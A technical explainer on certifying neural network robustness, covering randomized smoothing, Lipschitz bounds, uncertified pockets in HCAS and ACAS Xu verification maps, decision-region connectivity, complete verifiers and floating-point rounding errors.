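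The certification procedure leaves more area uncertified where several classes meet. For simplicity, it replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, so it abstains whenever the top class has less than half the votes. If three classes have 40%, 30% and 30% of the votes, the procedure abstains, although the full formula would give a radius of 0.14σ.

Drawing such a map is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, so a grid of 100 by 100 points would take about 42 hours on the same graphics card. If each point has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, the 10,000 points would have at most ten false certificates on average.

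### Narrow regions shrink and vanish

The band surrounds the smoothed classifier's boundary, which can differ greatly from the base classifier's. Suppose the base classifier gives one label inside a strip of width 1 and another on both sides. At the centre of the strip, the share of votes for the strip's label is 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1. The next table shows how the strip changes as σ increases, assuming unlimited votes.

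| σ | Votes for the strip's label at its centre | Width of the strip after smoothing | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.4% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 52.5% | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 38.3% | gone | 0.30, for the other label |

The strip vanishes once σ exceeds 0.74. At σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the map shows only the other label where the strip used to be, with no white. The certificates are correct for the smoothed classifier, but anyone who applied them to the base classifier would miss a whole decision region.

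The row for σ = 0.5 shows a different error. The centre of the strip is 0.47 from the smoothed boundary, but its certified radius is only 0.24. On a map with ε = 0.3 the entire strip is white, though a perfect verifier of the smoothed classifier would certify its middle third. The certified radius is exact only for a single flat boundary, and in a strip about as narrow as the noise, the noise crosses both boundaries.

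Smoothing also moves the decision boundary inward at corners. In Leino's example, class 0 needs both noisy inputs to be negative. On the diagonal, this happens half the time at a distance of 0.77σ from the corner, so smoothing relabels the tip of the region as class 1. For a corner formed by ten surfaces at right angles, the boundary moves about 4.7σ along the diagonal. As Leino notes, smoothing replaces the sharp corner with a curve, but this changes the labels of points near the corner.

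Randomized smoothing shrinks compact regions most when the input has many dimensions. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) considers a ball-shaped region of radius 1 in a two-class problem. Smoothing eliminates the region at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, which at both thresholds is close to the ball's radius, so about half the noisy copies of the centre land outside. By the same reasoning, the threshold for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would be about 0.036.

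Training the base classifier on noisy images makes compact regions larger and partly compensates. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers this way and still found large differences between classes. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy on the best class fell from 93% to 73%, while on the worst it fell from 68% to 21%. The average certified radius of correctly classified images grew steadily with σ. Counting errors as zero, however, the average over all images peaked at about 0.5 and then declined. (Accuracy is an indirect measure of a region's size, since noisy training also moves the boundaries.)

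### The same test on different classifiers

Brau and colleagues rewrite randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate. If p_c(x) is the share of votes for class c, the score Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such scores therefore changes by at most K = 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing that difference by K gives the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues.

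The band's width is then Kε/g, as before. Beside a flat boundary between two classes, the score difference grows at exactly 2/σ, so g = K and the band has no excess width. In the strip at σ = 0.5, K is 4, but the difference grows from zero at the edge to 0.95 at the centre, an average slope of about 2, so the certified radius there is about half the true distance.

| Method | Source of the excess band | What shrinks it | What cannot be removed |
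|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | K is larger than the slope near the boundary | a tighter K; training for an even slope | ε on each side of the network's boundary |
| Lipschitz bound on a piecewise-linear network | the certified frontier also has sharp corners | more linear pieces; curved activation functions | the same, plus some excess at corners |
| Exact signed-distance score | none | nothing to shrink | ε on each side of the boundary |
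| Randomized smoothing | too few votes; boundaries that bend or lie close together on the scale of σ | more votes; smaller σ, as long as ε stays below the ceiling | ε on each side of the smoothed classifier's boundary |

The remaining ε is unavoidable as long as the guarantee allows no change of label at all.

### Work of 2025 and 2026

Recent Lipschitz research mostly changes the network and its training and leaves the test unchanged. According to Brau and colleagues, BRONet (2025) uses a training loss that stops rewarding extra margin on images that already have more than enough, so training can focus on images inside the band. LipNeXt (2026) keeps each layer's stretch factor at exactly 1 during training and extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters. It also uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, so whether its K is valid depends on rounding throughout the computation.

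Lipschitz bounds are still difficult to obtain for transformers. A transformer's central component, the attention layer, multiplies the input by itself, so its slope grows with the size of the input and no single K covers all inputs. Researchers have built substitutes with finite bounds, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. Smoothing avoids this problem because it treats the base classifier as a black box, but it is much slower. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images than GloRo, 64.2% against 58.4%, but took over ten hours instead of 0.4 seconds.

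Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine the two methods by adding random noise inside a network of Lipschitz layers. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they report certified accuracy of 56.7% for their hybrid, 51.4% for the best smoothing method at the same noise level and 49.9% for the best Lipschitz network. The comparison warrants caution because, for ImageNet, they list a certified accuracy of zero for plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues had reported 49%.

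The hybrid's certificate also depends on a doubtful bound. Dhar and colleagues build the network from blocks that can each double the distance between two inputs, and they state that a stack of these blocks can also at most double it. Stretch factors normally multiply, so the general bound for ten blocks is a factor of 1,024. Unless the architecture keeps the total factor to 2, certificates calculated with that value could extend across a decision boundary.

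## Why can an uncertified pocket appear inside a certified region?

A pocket, like a band, stays white because the surrounding label's smallest lead μ in a box is no larger than the looseness L there. This lead is always small along a decision boundary, but inside a region something else must lower μ or raise L.

μ is negative in a real island, where the classifier gives another label, and also where another label occurs at some value of an input that the map does not show. In a near-tie, the margin gets close to zero without changing sign. L can be large because the bounds are loose there, or because the program used up its splitting budget before the boxes were small enough. With a fixpoint network such as the HCAS monDEQ, the verifier may also fail to enclose the fixpoints, which leaves it with no bound.

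### One formula, three pockets

Suppose a classifier has one input s between −1 and 1 and two classes, A and B, and A leads B by

m(s) = δ + |s|

A small network can compute this as δ + 2ReLU(s) − s. If s is positive, the last two terms give 2s − s = s, and if s is negative they give −s. The lead is smallest at s = 0, where it equals δ. For a box from a to b, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound

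δ + 2ReLU(a) − b

With δ = 0.1, A leads by at least 0.1 everywhere and there is no decision boundary. If we cut the range into eight boxes of width 0.25, the box from 0 to 0.25 has a lower bound of 0.1 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.15, so it stays uncertified, while the other seven are certified. Halving the uncertified box gives lower bounds of −0.025 and 0.1. Halving the half that failed gives 0.0375 and 0.1, so the pocket is gone after two rounds of splitting.

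The pocket lies to the right of zero although the margin is symmetric. Left of zero, the ReLU is zero and the formula reduces to δ − s. The input appears only once, so the interval bound is exact. Right of zero, the input appears twice, so the bound is too low by the width of the box.

With δ = 0, the classes tie at the single point s = 0, and A leads everywhere else. No box that contains this point can be certified. Interval bounds leave three boxes uncertified at every box width: the two that touch s = 0 and the next one to the right, whose bound is exactly zero. Each round of splitting halves the uncertified region but never removes it.

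With δ = −0.01, B wins between −0.01 and 0.01, which is a real island of width 0.02. Running the network at the centre of each box of width 0.25 does not reveal it, because the nearest centres are at −0.125 and 0.125, where A leads by 0.115.

The table gives the total width that interval bounds fail to certify for A:

| Box width | δ = 0.1 (no boundary) | δ = 0 (one tie) | δ = −0.01 (island) |
|---|---|---|---|
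| 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 1/64 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 1/128 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| 1/256 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.022 |

The tie and the island produce identical maps down to a box width of 1/64. At smaller widths, the white area around the tie keeps halving, while the white area around the island levels off at 0.02. If the program also tries to certify boxes for B, it first succeeds at a width of 1/128, and a spot of B's colour appears with white on both sides. Testing the box centres reveals the island slightly earlier, at 1/64.

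The same formula with a tiny positive δ describes a near-tie. The program certifies the box just to the right of zero once the box's width is below δ, which takes two rounds of splitting for δ = 0.1 and eight for δ = 0.001. If the program stops after seven rounds when δ = 0.001, the map doesn't show whether A barely wins or barely loses in the middle.

With two inputs, the margin 0.1 + |x| + |y| produces an uncertified pocket surrounded by certified area. A leads by at least 0.1 everywhere, but on a grid of 64 boxes of width 0.25, interval bounds leave five boxes uncertified in the shape of a plus sign. Three rounds of splitting remove this pocket.

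### Bounds that are loose in one place

Looseness varies from box to box, and where it is high depends on the method. Linear bounds certify the box from 0 to 0.25 in the one-input example because the ReLU stays on throughout it. They can fail on a box that contains the point where the ReLU switches. Take δ = 0.1 and the box from −0.125 to 0.125. A lower bound on the margin needs a line below the ReLU's graph, such as λs with a slope λ between 0 and 1. This gives

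m(s) ≥ 0.1 + (2λ − 1)s

DeepPoly sets λ to either 0 or 1. Both values give a bound of −0.025, so the box stays white. With λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.1, which is exact.

A verifier can therefore search for better slopes, though this takes more time. CRAFT runs this search for inputs that it has almost certified. On an MNIST network with 87 hidden values, Müller and colleagues certified 24 of 100 images without the search and 30 with it. The network and the images were the same, so the choice of slopes was the only obstacle for six of the images.

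In a larger network, the looseness from many switching neurons adds up. A pocket can appear far from any boundary if enough neurons switch within the same boxes and their combined looseness exceeds the margin there.

### A splitting budget that runs out

If a pocket comes only from loose bounds, small enough boxes would close it, provided that the looseness goes to zero as the boxes shrink. But every program stops at some box size, number of attempts or time limit. The pockets that remain are the places that needed the most splitting, so a limit that is enough for most of the map can still leave a few of them uncertified.

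Raising the limit soon requires a lot of computation. Ten more rounds of halving all three sides split one uncertified HCAS box into more than a billion pieces if none is certified earlier.

### No enclosure of the fixpoints

If CRAFT never finds an enclosure that lies inside an earlier one, the box stays uncertified (white), however large the margin is. Such a pocket can appear with no decision boundary or near-tie nearby.

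Müller and colleagues describe several ways the search can fail. A new enclosure may never fit inside an earlier one, even if CRAFT computed every step exactly. If one does fit, CRAFT may miss it because its test is fast but incomplete. Approximation errors at each step can also accumulate until the enclosures grow without limit, even though the set of true fixpoints for the box is bounded.

The incomplete test is probably the smallest of these problems. On a network with 40 hidden values, it was on average only 1.8% less precise than a nearly exact test that took more than 10,000 times as long. The size of the enclosures matters more. CRAFT usually enlarges them on purpose during its search, because a loose enclosure shrinks noticeably at the next step, while a tight one hardly changes. When Müller and colleagues turned off this enlargement for the network with 87 hidden values, CRAFT found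 valid enclosures for only 50 of 100 images and certified 9 instead of 30.

With the chosen settings, CRAFT found an enclosure for all 100 images on each of seven image classifiers. This makes it less likely that the search fails on HCAS too, but the boxes in a domain-splitting run differ from those around images and can start out very large.

### A boundary in an input that the map does not show

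A pocket on a slab can come from a label that occurs at only a few values of the hidden inputs. Let h be the difference in heading from −90°, between −0.5° and 0.5°, and suppose "strong right" leads at map position (x, y) by

m = 0.49 − h + x² + y²

On the slice at h = 0, this lead is at least 0.49, so a map of the slice is one solid colour. Another advisory wins only if h exceeds 0.49 + x² + y². Within the slab, that happens only in the last hundredth of a degree of h and within 0.1 of the origin. Even a perfect verifier would therefore leave a white disc of radius 0.1 on the map of the slab.

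The pocket is the tip of a larger region of the other advisory, not an island. This region extends into the slab from one side. At h = 1.49, outside the slab, it is a disc of radius 1, and the disc keeps growing with h.

### Islands in collision-avoidance networks

The clearest evidence of unexpected labels inside a region comes from the ACAS Xu family of collision-avoidance networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) analysed one of these networks exactly along straight lines. Their method, ExactLine, finds every linear piece along a line and calculates where two advisories tie, as an exact drawing does on a slice. For a fixed number of layers, its running time grows only polynomially with layer size, and it often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

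Along one line of inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance to an intruder approaching head-on and found a stretch of "strong left" within an otherwise unbroken stretch of "weak left". Sampling points along the same line missed the "strong left" stretch, just as the tests at the centres missed the island in the formula.

They then drew enough of these lines to cover the plane around the aircraft. The picture showed clear regions of strong turns where the network otherwise advised weak ones. It also showed a large area behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. Most of this did not show up at a typical sampling density.

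These results prove that the unexpected advisories occur, but not that the regions are isolated. A line can cross the tip of a large "strong left" region whose main body lies off the line. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and even the picture made of many lines varies only two of them and holds the other three fixed.

Two years earlier, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, had searched the same family with a complete verifier. They grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs into clusters, splitting each cluster until all its inputs had the same correct advisory. They then took the 40 densest clusters, where a change of advisory would be most surprising, and gave the verifier Reluplex up to 12 hours on each. It proved 18 clusters safe and found inputs with a wrong advisory in 6. On 12 others it ran out of time for some or all of the rival advisories. (Their account leaves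 the remaining four clusters unexplained.)

The developers of the networks wanted counterexamples that kept the heading and both speeds at values found in nearby correct inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search on two planes through each of the six clusters, with those three inputs fixed. In two clusters, neither plane contained a counterexample, so a map of either plane would not have shown the wrong advisory found elsewhere in the cluster. The other four clusters still had counterexamples. In some of the errors, the network advised "strong left" instead of "strong right".

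ACAS Xu experts confirmed that these were errors but described them as small-range or border cases that were not crucial. This suggests that many were places where an ordinary decision boundary runs slightly into a cluster, rather than isolated pockets.

Uncertified pockets can also appear inside clusters that were proved safe. Gopinath and colleagues measured each cluster's radius as a straight-line distance, but Reluplex could only limit the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. With five inputs, the diamond-shaped region it checked has about 5% of the volume of the ball with the same radius.

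Verifiers keep finding counterexamples in this family, most recently in the 2026 competition. But a single counterexample does not show how far the area with its label extends or whether that area connects to a larger region.

### Are decision regions in one piece?

A region is connected if any two of its inputs can be joined by a path that stays inside it. An island is cut off from all other inputs with its label. So if every decision region of a classifier is connected, the label of any island occurs nowhere else.

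Some narrow networks provably have connected decision regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) gives the conditions: no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous, always increasing and able to take any value. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, adds that disconnected regions require at least one layer with more units than the network has inputs. In the same setting, networks without such a layer and with two or more inputs have no bounded regions, which would rule out any island enclosed on all sides.

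A network that violates the width condition can have a disconnected decision region. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) constructs a small example in which the region for the first class consists of two half-planes, where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4, and the other class fills the strip between them. The HCAS network can't satisfy the condition because it computes five scores from three inputs, so these theorems do not rule out an island in its decision regions.

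Experiments suggest that wide networks can have connected regions too. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between inputs that the ImageNet classifier CaffeNet labels the same. They first tried the straight line. If part of it had another label, they moved its midpoint into the right region and repeated the procedure on both halves.

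The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings and found a path between every pair. In the first setting, both images were photographs. In the other two, one image started as a photograph of something else or as random noise and was perturbed until CaffeNet gave it the required label. These two settings are the most relevant to pockets, because if a perturbation had pushed an image into an island, no path could have led out.

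This is good evidence that the adversarial inputs they tested belong to large regions, but weaker evidence that islands don't exist, because an attack is unlikely to land in a very small one. They checked each path only at sampled points, so a path could also have crossed a thin strip with another label between those points.

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) studied loops instead of paths. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which the label never changes. Their program covers the loop with a mesh, tests points on it, divides any patch that fails, and moves mesh points with the wrong label back into the region. Once a patch's corners differ by at most half a grey level per pixel on average, the program accepts the patch by checking only its corners.

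The program filled all 6,000 loops tested on six ImageNet classifiers. On the smaller CIFAR-100 images, it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights, whose scores had been adjusted so that more than one class would occur. In a test region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less.

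Being able to fill a loop is little evidence about whether a region contains islands. On a flat sheet, a string looped around an island catches on it when pulled tight. In three dimensions the string can slip over the island, and with thousands of input dimensions it has even more room to do so. Only something like a tunnel, which passes all the way through the region, can hold the string. Swaminathan and Akgün's program also moves the filling surface away from other labels wherever the surface meets them, so the surface could pass around an island and the program would still report success.

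A closer check of two of their surfaces found that six of 8,450 sampled points had the wrong label, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small. On a map, those points would lie in tiny pockets, but the check doesn't show whether the pockets are islands or the tips of larger regions.

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua take a different view in a 2022 workshop paper, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*. They call the boundary "highly fractured" and argue that areas with wrong labels surround every clean image. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran several attacks on an image of the digit 1, built boxes from the results, and sampled 1,000 images from each box. In one box, the attacked network misclassified 91.5% of the samples and the other nine misclassified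 none.

This shows that the position of such areas can depend on chance in training. But Shu and colleagues did not test whether the areas connect to larger regions, so their results are compatible with those of Fawzi and colleagues. They also used large neighbourhoods, with samples at straight-line distances of 4.9 to 22.6 from the original. For comparison, the distance between an all-black and an all-white MNIST image is 28.

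Training data can also contribute to these pockets. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) shows a toy classifier with two inputs in which one label's region has two separate pieces and a hole. The regions of the other two labels have odd bulges, which the survey attributes to outliers in the training data.

These findings mean that a region with another label inside a pocket on a slice may be the tip of a larger region or the cross-section of a tunnel, rather than an isolated region. For image classifiers, the paths found by Fawzi and colleagues make those explanations more likely. They also show how a slice can be misleading. On a flat cross-section, the straight line between two images with the same label crosses four other regions, but a bent path that leaves the plane avoids all of them. An ImageNet classifier can have 150,528 inputs, so a path can leave the plane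 in many directions, whereas for HCAS it can do so only by changing the heading.

### Which causes fit the HCAS pocket?

None of the six causes conflicts with what Müller and colleagues published about the HCAS pocket. Each would leave a different trace in data that they did not report:

| Cause | What would be true in the pocket | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Real island | the network gives another advisory, cut off from the rest of its region | the network's output at points in the pocket, and how far any other advisory extends |
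| Near-tie | "strong right" leads by very little | the smallest margin found there |
| Boundary at another heading | another advisory occurs at some headings in the slab and belongs to a larger region | maps at neighbouring headings |
| Loose bounds | "strong right" leads clearly, but the bound is too low | CRAFT's bounds, or those of another verifier |
| Exhausted budget | smaller boxes would get certificates | the smallest box size or the limit on attempts |
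| No enclosure | CRAFT never computed a valid bound | whether CRAFT found enclosures for these boxes |

If the coloured tiles around the pocket are certified for the full degree of heading, "strong right" encloses the pocket within the slab, so any other advisory inside the pocket can connect to a larger region only through the slab's faces at −90.5° and −89.5°.

The shape of the gap also gives a clue to its cause. On a map, the inputs at which a single ReLU switches usually form a curve, so looseness from one neuron would tend to produce a white streak where the margin is small enough. A compact spot suggests that several such curves meet or that the margin also dips there. With a limit on splitting, a near-tie and loose bounds would be enough to produce a pocket, even if neither were extreme.

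An actual island, where the network gives a different advisory, is also plausible. The network is probably interpolating across almost the whole slab, and exact analysis of the related ACAS Xu networks has found strong advisories inside regions of weak ones. Müller and colleagues do not report how common pockets are elsewhere in the HCAS input space, which would also help to know.

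## How can one tell whether a pocket is real instability or a loose bound?

A pocket is real instability if at least one input in it has a different label from the surrounding region, and only a loose bound if every input in it provably has the surrounding label. The tests below start with the fastest, and one can stop at the first that settles the question.

### Searching for a counterexample

The simplest test is to run the network at random points in the uncertified box. If any point gets a different label, the instability is real. On a slab, the samples must also vary the hidden inputs, because the other label may occur at only a few headings.

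If other labels fill a share p of the box, n independent uniform samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of a hit therefore requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

For an island that fills one part in 10,000 of the box, n is 29,956. If 30,000 samples produce no hit, we can be 95% confident that other labels fill less than one part in 10,000 of the box, but a smaller island may still exist.

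The number of samples grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the island is a cube with sides a tenth as long as the box's:

| Inputs | Island's share of the box | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 784 | 1 in 10^784 | about 3 × 10^784 |

An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and in that many dimensions a cube that fills one part in 10,000 of the box's volume has sides 98.8% as long as the box's. A search with 30,000 samples would therefore reliably find only a cube almost as wide as the box.

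A gradient attack directs the search using the gradient of m_c, the surrounding label's lead, which shows which small change in the input lowers that lead fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a step to lower the lead, moving the point back into the box whenever it leaves. For their image classifiers, Müller and colleagues used 50 steps, 20 restarts and every rival class as a target.

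An attack can start outside the island, as long as the lead falls towards the island from that point. If such points fill 1% of the box, 299 random starts give a 95% chance that at least one reaches the island, but 20 starts give only an 18% chance. At 50 steps per start, 299 starts take 14,950 steps, about half the number of random samples needed for the same 95% chance of hitting an island that fills one part in 10,000 of the box. Each step takes more computation than a sample, however. The attack's advantage is usually much larger with many inputs, where random samples almost never hit a small island.

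A failed attack doesn't prove that the label is constant. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted 206 counterexamples in its networks and trained the networks to hide them from attacks.

Even if the attack finds no label change, the lowest lead it found limits how large the true minimum can be. If that lead is 0.12 and the verifier's lower bound is −0.03, the true minimum lies between them and the bound is loose by at most 0.15. If the lowest lead is 0.000001, the pocket contains at least a near-tie, and rounding errors may decide the label there.

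### Splitting further

If smaller boxes certify the whole pocket, the original bound was too loose. If some boxes still fail, the way their bounds change with box size gives a clue to the cause. Suppose the looseness is twice the box width. The table shows the lowest bound in the pocket for three possible values of the true minimum lead:

| Box width | True minimum 0.05 | True minimum 0 (tie) | True minimum −0.02 (another label) |
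|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

In the first case, the bound turns positive at a width of 0.02. With a tie, the bound halves at every step and never becomes positive. If another label occurs, the bound approaches −0.02 and stays negative.

One can estimate the true minimum before the splitting is finished. If the looseness is proportional to the box width w, and ℓ(w) is the lowest bound at that width, then

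true minimum ≈ 2ℓ(w/2) − ℓ(w)

In the first case, the bounds −0.11 and −0.03 give an estimate of 2(−0.03) + 0.11 = 0.05, although neither box width produced a certificate. If looseness is proportional to w², the estimate is instead (4ℓ(w/2) − ℓ(w))/3. Looseness can change abruptly when a ReLU stops switching within the boxes, so it is best to compare several widths.

These estimates are not proofs, so the next step is to run the network at the centres of the boxes with the lowest bounds and start new attacks there. If an island is causing the failure, these boxes converge on it.

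Results from CRAFT, the verifier used for the HCAS map, need an extra check because part of the enlargement it deliberately adds when searching for an enclosure doesn't shrink with the box. Whatever remains after tightening may cause most of the looseness when the boxes are very small. If the bounds stop improving while the lead at the box centres stays well above zero, the verifier's settings are a more likely cause than an island.

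### Tightening the bounds on the same boxes

Another test is to keep the boxes unchanged and use a tighter relaxation. If this or any other sound verifier certifies a previously uncertified box, the earlier bound was too loose there. If the tighter relaxation also fails, the pocket remains undecided.

CRAFT has several options for checking whether a pocket comes from a loose bound. One is to run its search for better ReLU slopes on every box in the pocket, instead of only on those it has almost certified. Another is to use one solver to find an enclosure and a second to tighten it. On the MNIST network with 87 hidden values, using both solvers certified 30 of 100 images, compared with 27 using only the first.

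There are few other verifiers for monDEQs. SemiSDP, an earlier one, handles at most 87 hidden values, so it can't handle the HCAS network, which has 100. It was also less precise than CRAFT in most comparisons. For example, on a network with 40 hidden values and ε = 0.05, SemiSDP certified 18 of 100 images and CRAFT certified 36.

Relaxations are most likely to fail on inputs that are only just robust. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened 32 MNIST images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just certify them. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the original images but none of the darkened ones, although MIPVerify certified them all.

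### Complete methods

MIPVerify turns the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input v between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, and output y. One can encode it exactly with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ua, y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal v. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The solver then minimises the lead over the box, subject to these conditions for every ReLU that may switch. In exact arithmetic, a positive minimum proves that the label is constant, and an input that attains a negative minimum is a counterexample. The size of the minimum also distinguishes a near-tie from a clear lead.

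Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can stop as soon as they determine the sign of the minimum, which saves time but leaves its exact value unknown. If a complete method reaches its time limit, the pocket remains undecided. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses measures of an instance's difficulty to identify the cause of a timeout, such as loose relaxations or poor branching.

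GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, introduced, calculates the exact distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. It uses the flat-sided pieces of input space on which a ReLU network is linear:

1. Find the piece that contains the input.
2. Calculate the distance to each side of the piece and to any decision boundary inside it, and add these distances to a list.
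3. Take the nearest item off the list. If it is a decision boundary, stop.
4. Otherwise, cross that side into the next piece and repeat from step 2.

In the earlier example with the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), suppose we start at (0.3, 0.4) and measure straight-line distance. The second ReLU is off there, so the margin is x₁ + x₂. The nearest side of this linear piece is the line x₁ = x₂, at a distance of 0.071. Beyond it both ReLUs are on and the margin is 2x₂, so the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 0, at a distance of 0.4. The other side of the first piece is farther away, at 0.495, so GeoCert stops and returns 0.4.

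GeoCert takes items off the list nearest first, so the distance to the latest item is a proven lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Stopping early therefore still gives a valid point certificate. A counterexample found by an attack can also speed up the search by limiting how far GeoCert has to look.

To test an uncertified box, one can rescale the inputs so that the box becomes a cube, then use GeoCert to find the decision boundary nearest its centre, measuring distance as the largest change in any input. If the nearest boundary is more than half a side away, the whole box has one label. If it is closer, GeoCert returns a boundary point inside the box.

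The amount of computation GeoCert needs depends on how many linear pieces it has to visit. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) cites an upper limit on the expected number of these pieces that is exponential in the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. GeoCert therefore suits networks with few inputs. The paper's own algorithm, LayerCert, goes through the pieces layer by layer. Under certain conditions, it provably solves fewer and smaller optimisation problems than GeoCert, and it can use a fast verifier to rule out whole groups of pieces.

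### Complete methods for a fixpoint network

Sampling, gradient attacks and splitting all work on a monDEQ. But Müller and colleagues note that existing relaxation-based verifiers for ordinary networks would need substantial changes to handle fixpoint iterations. GeoCert relies on geometry that Jordan and colleagues establish only for ordinary, feed-forward networks.

A mixed-integer program can encode a monDEQ without representing the solver's iterations. The fixpoint satisfies z* = ReLU(Wz* + Ux + b), so the program can treat each entry of Wz* + Ux + b as the input v of a ReLU and the matching entry of z* as its output y. Since each input x has exactly one fixpoint, the ReLU conditions allow only the correct hidden values.

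For the HCAS network, the encoding needs at most 100 binary variables. It also needs limits l and u for every ReLU, which CRAFT's enclosure can supply. If CRAFT found no enclosure, a bound on how fast the fixpoint changes with the input could supply wider limits. Solving time is still exponential in the worst case, but in a small box many ReLUs may be unable to switch. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, MIPVerify handled image classifiers with several thousand ReLUs, although they had trained these networks to have fewer ReLUs that switch.

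Since a monDEQ is piecewise linear too, one could also search its pieces one by one, as GeoCert does. This would require extending the proof of Jordan and colleagues to monDEQs.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs ignore rounding error in the deployed program, and that error can be large. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier calculated.

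Jia and Rinard showed that this can also happen with normally trained networks. They took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, darkened them until MIPVerify could only just certify them, and searched for the point within ε where the lead was smallest. They then made tiny random changes around that point and ran the network with five standard implementations of its convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an input that MIPVerify had ruled out.

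The number of violations depended on the implementation, even though the networks' weights were the same. The Winograd algorithm, a fast method for graphics processors, produced violations for 32 of the 64 images, while ordinary matrix multiplication on the same processor produced them for 8. A certificate that holds for one program may therefore fail for another that runs the same network.

All these violations involved small leads. The search succeeded whenever the implementation computed a lead below 0.00000083 at the starting point, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. But no fixed threshold is safe for every network, because a final layer could multiply all the scores and their rounding errors by ten million. Jia and Rinard also warn against verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because the error in the verified distance could be much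 larger than that 0.00001 margin.

Rounding can also make a counterexample disappear. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples that stopped violating the property when the organisers ran them on different hardware. One of the two sets of results therefore allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. With a tolerance, however, one tool can prove a property while another "refutes" it with an input that violates it only within the tolerance. The 2026 organisers removed the tolerance for this reason, but Ladner and colleagues warn that counterexamples very close to a boundary may still change status depending on how the network runs.

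*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* attributes many of verifiers' incorrect claims to numerical tolerances, but it also reports a bug that made a popular verifier give false proofs. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

Jia and Rinard discuss several ways to account for rounding:

- **Safe rounding:** The verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and allows for the network's own rounding error. The proof then depends on how the deployed program orders its operations.
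- **Exact arithmetic:** The verifier calculates with fractions. This is likely to be slow, and the result holds only if the deployed network also calculates exactly.
- **Coarse numbers:** The network uses weights and activations from a widely spaced grid, so that rounding to the nearest allowed value removes any numerical error. This requires a different network.

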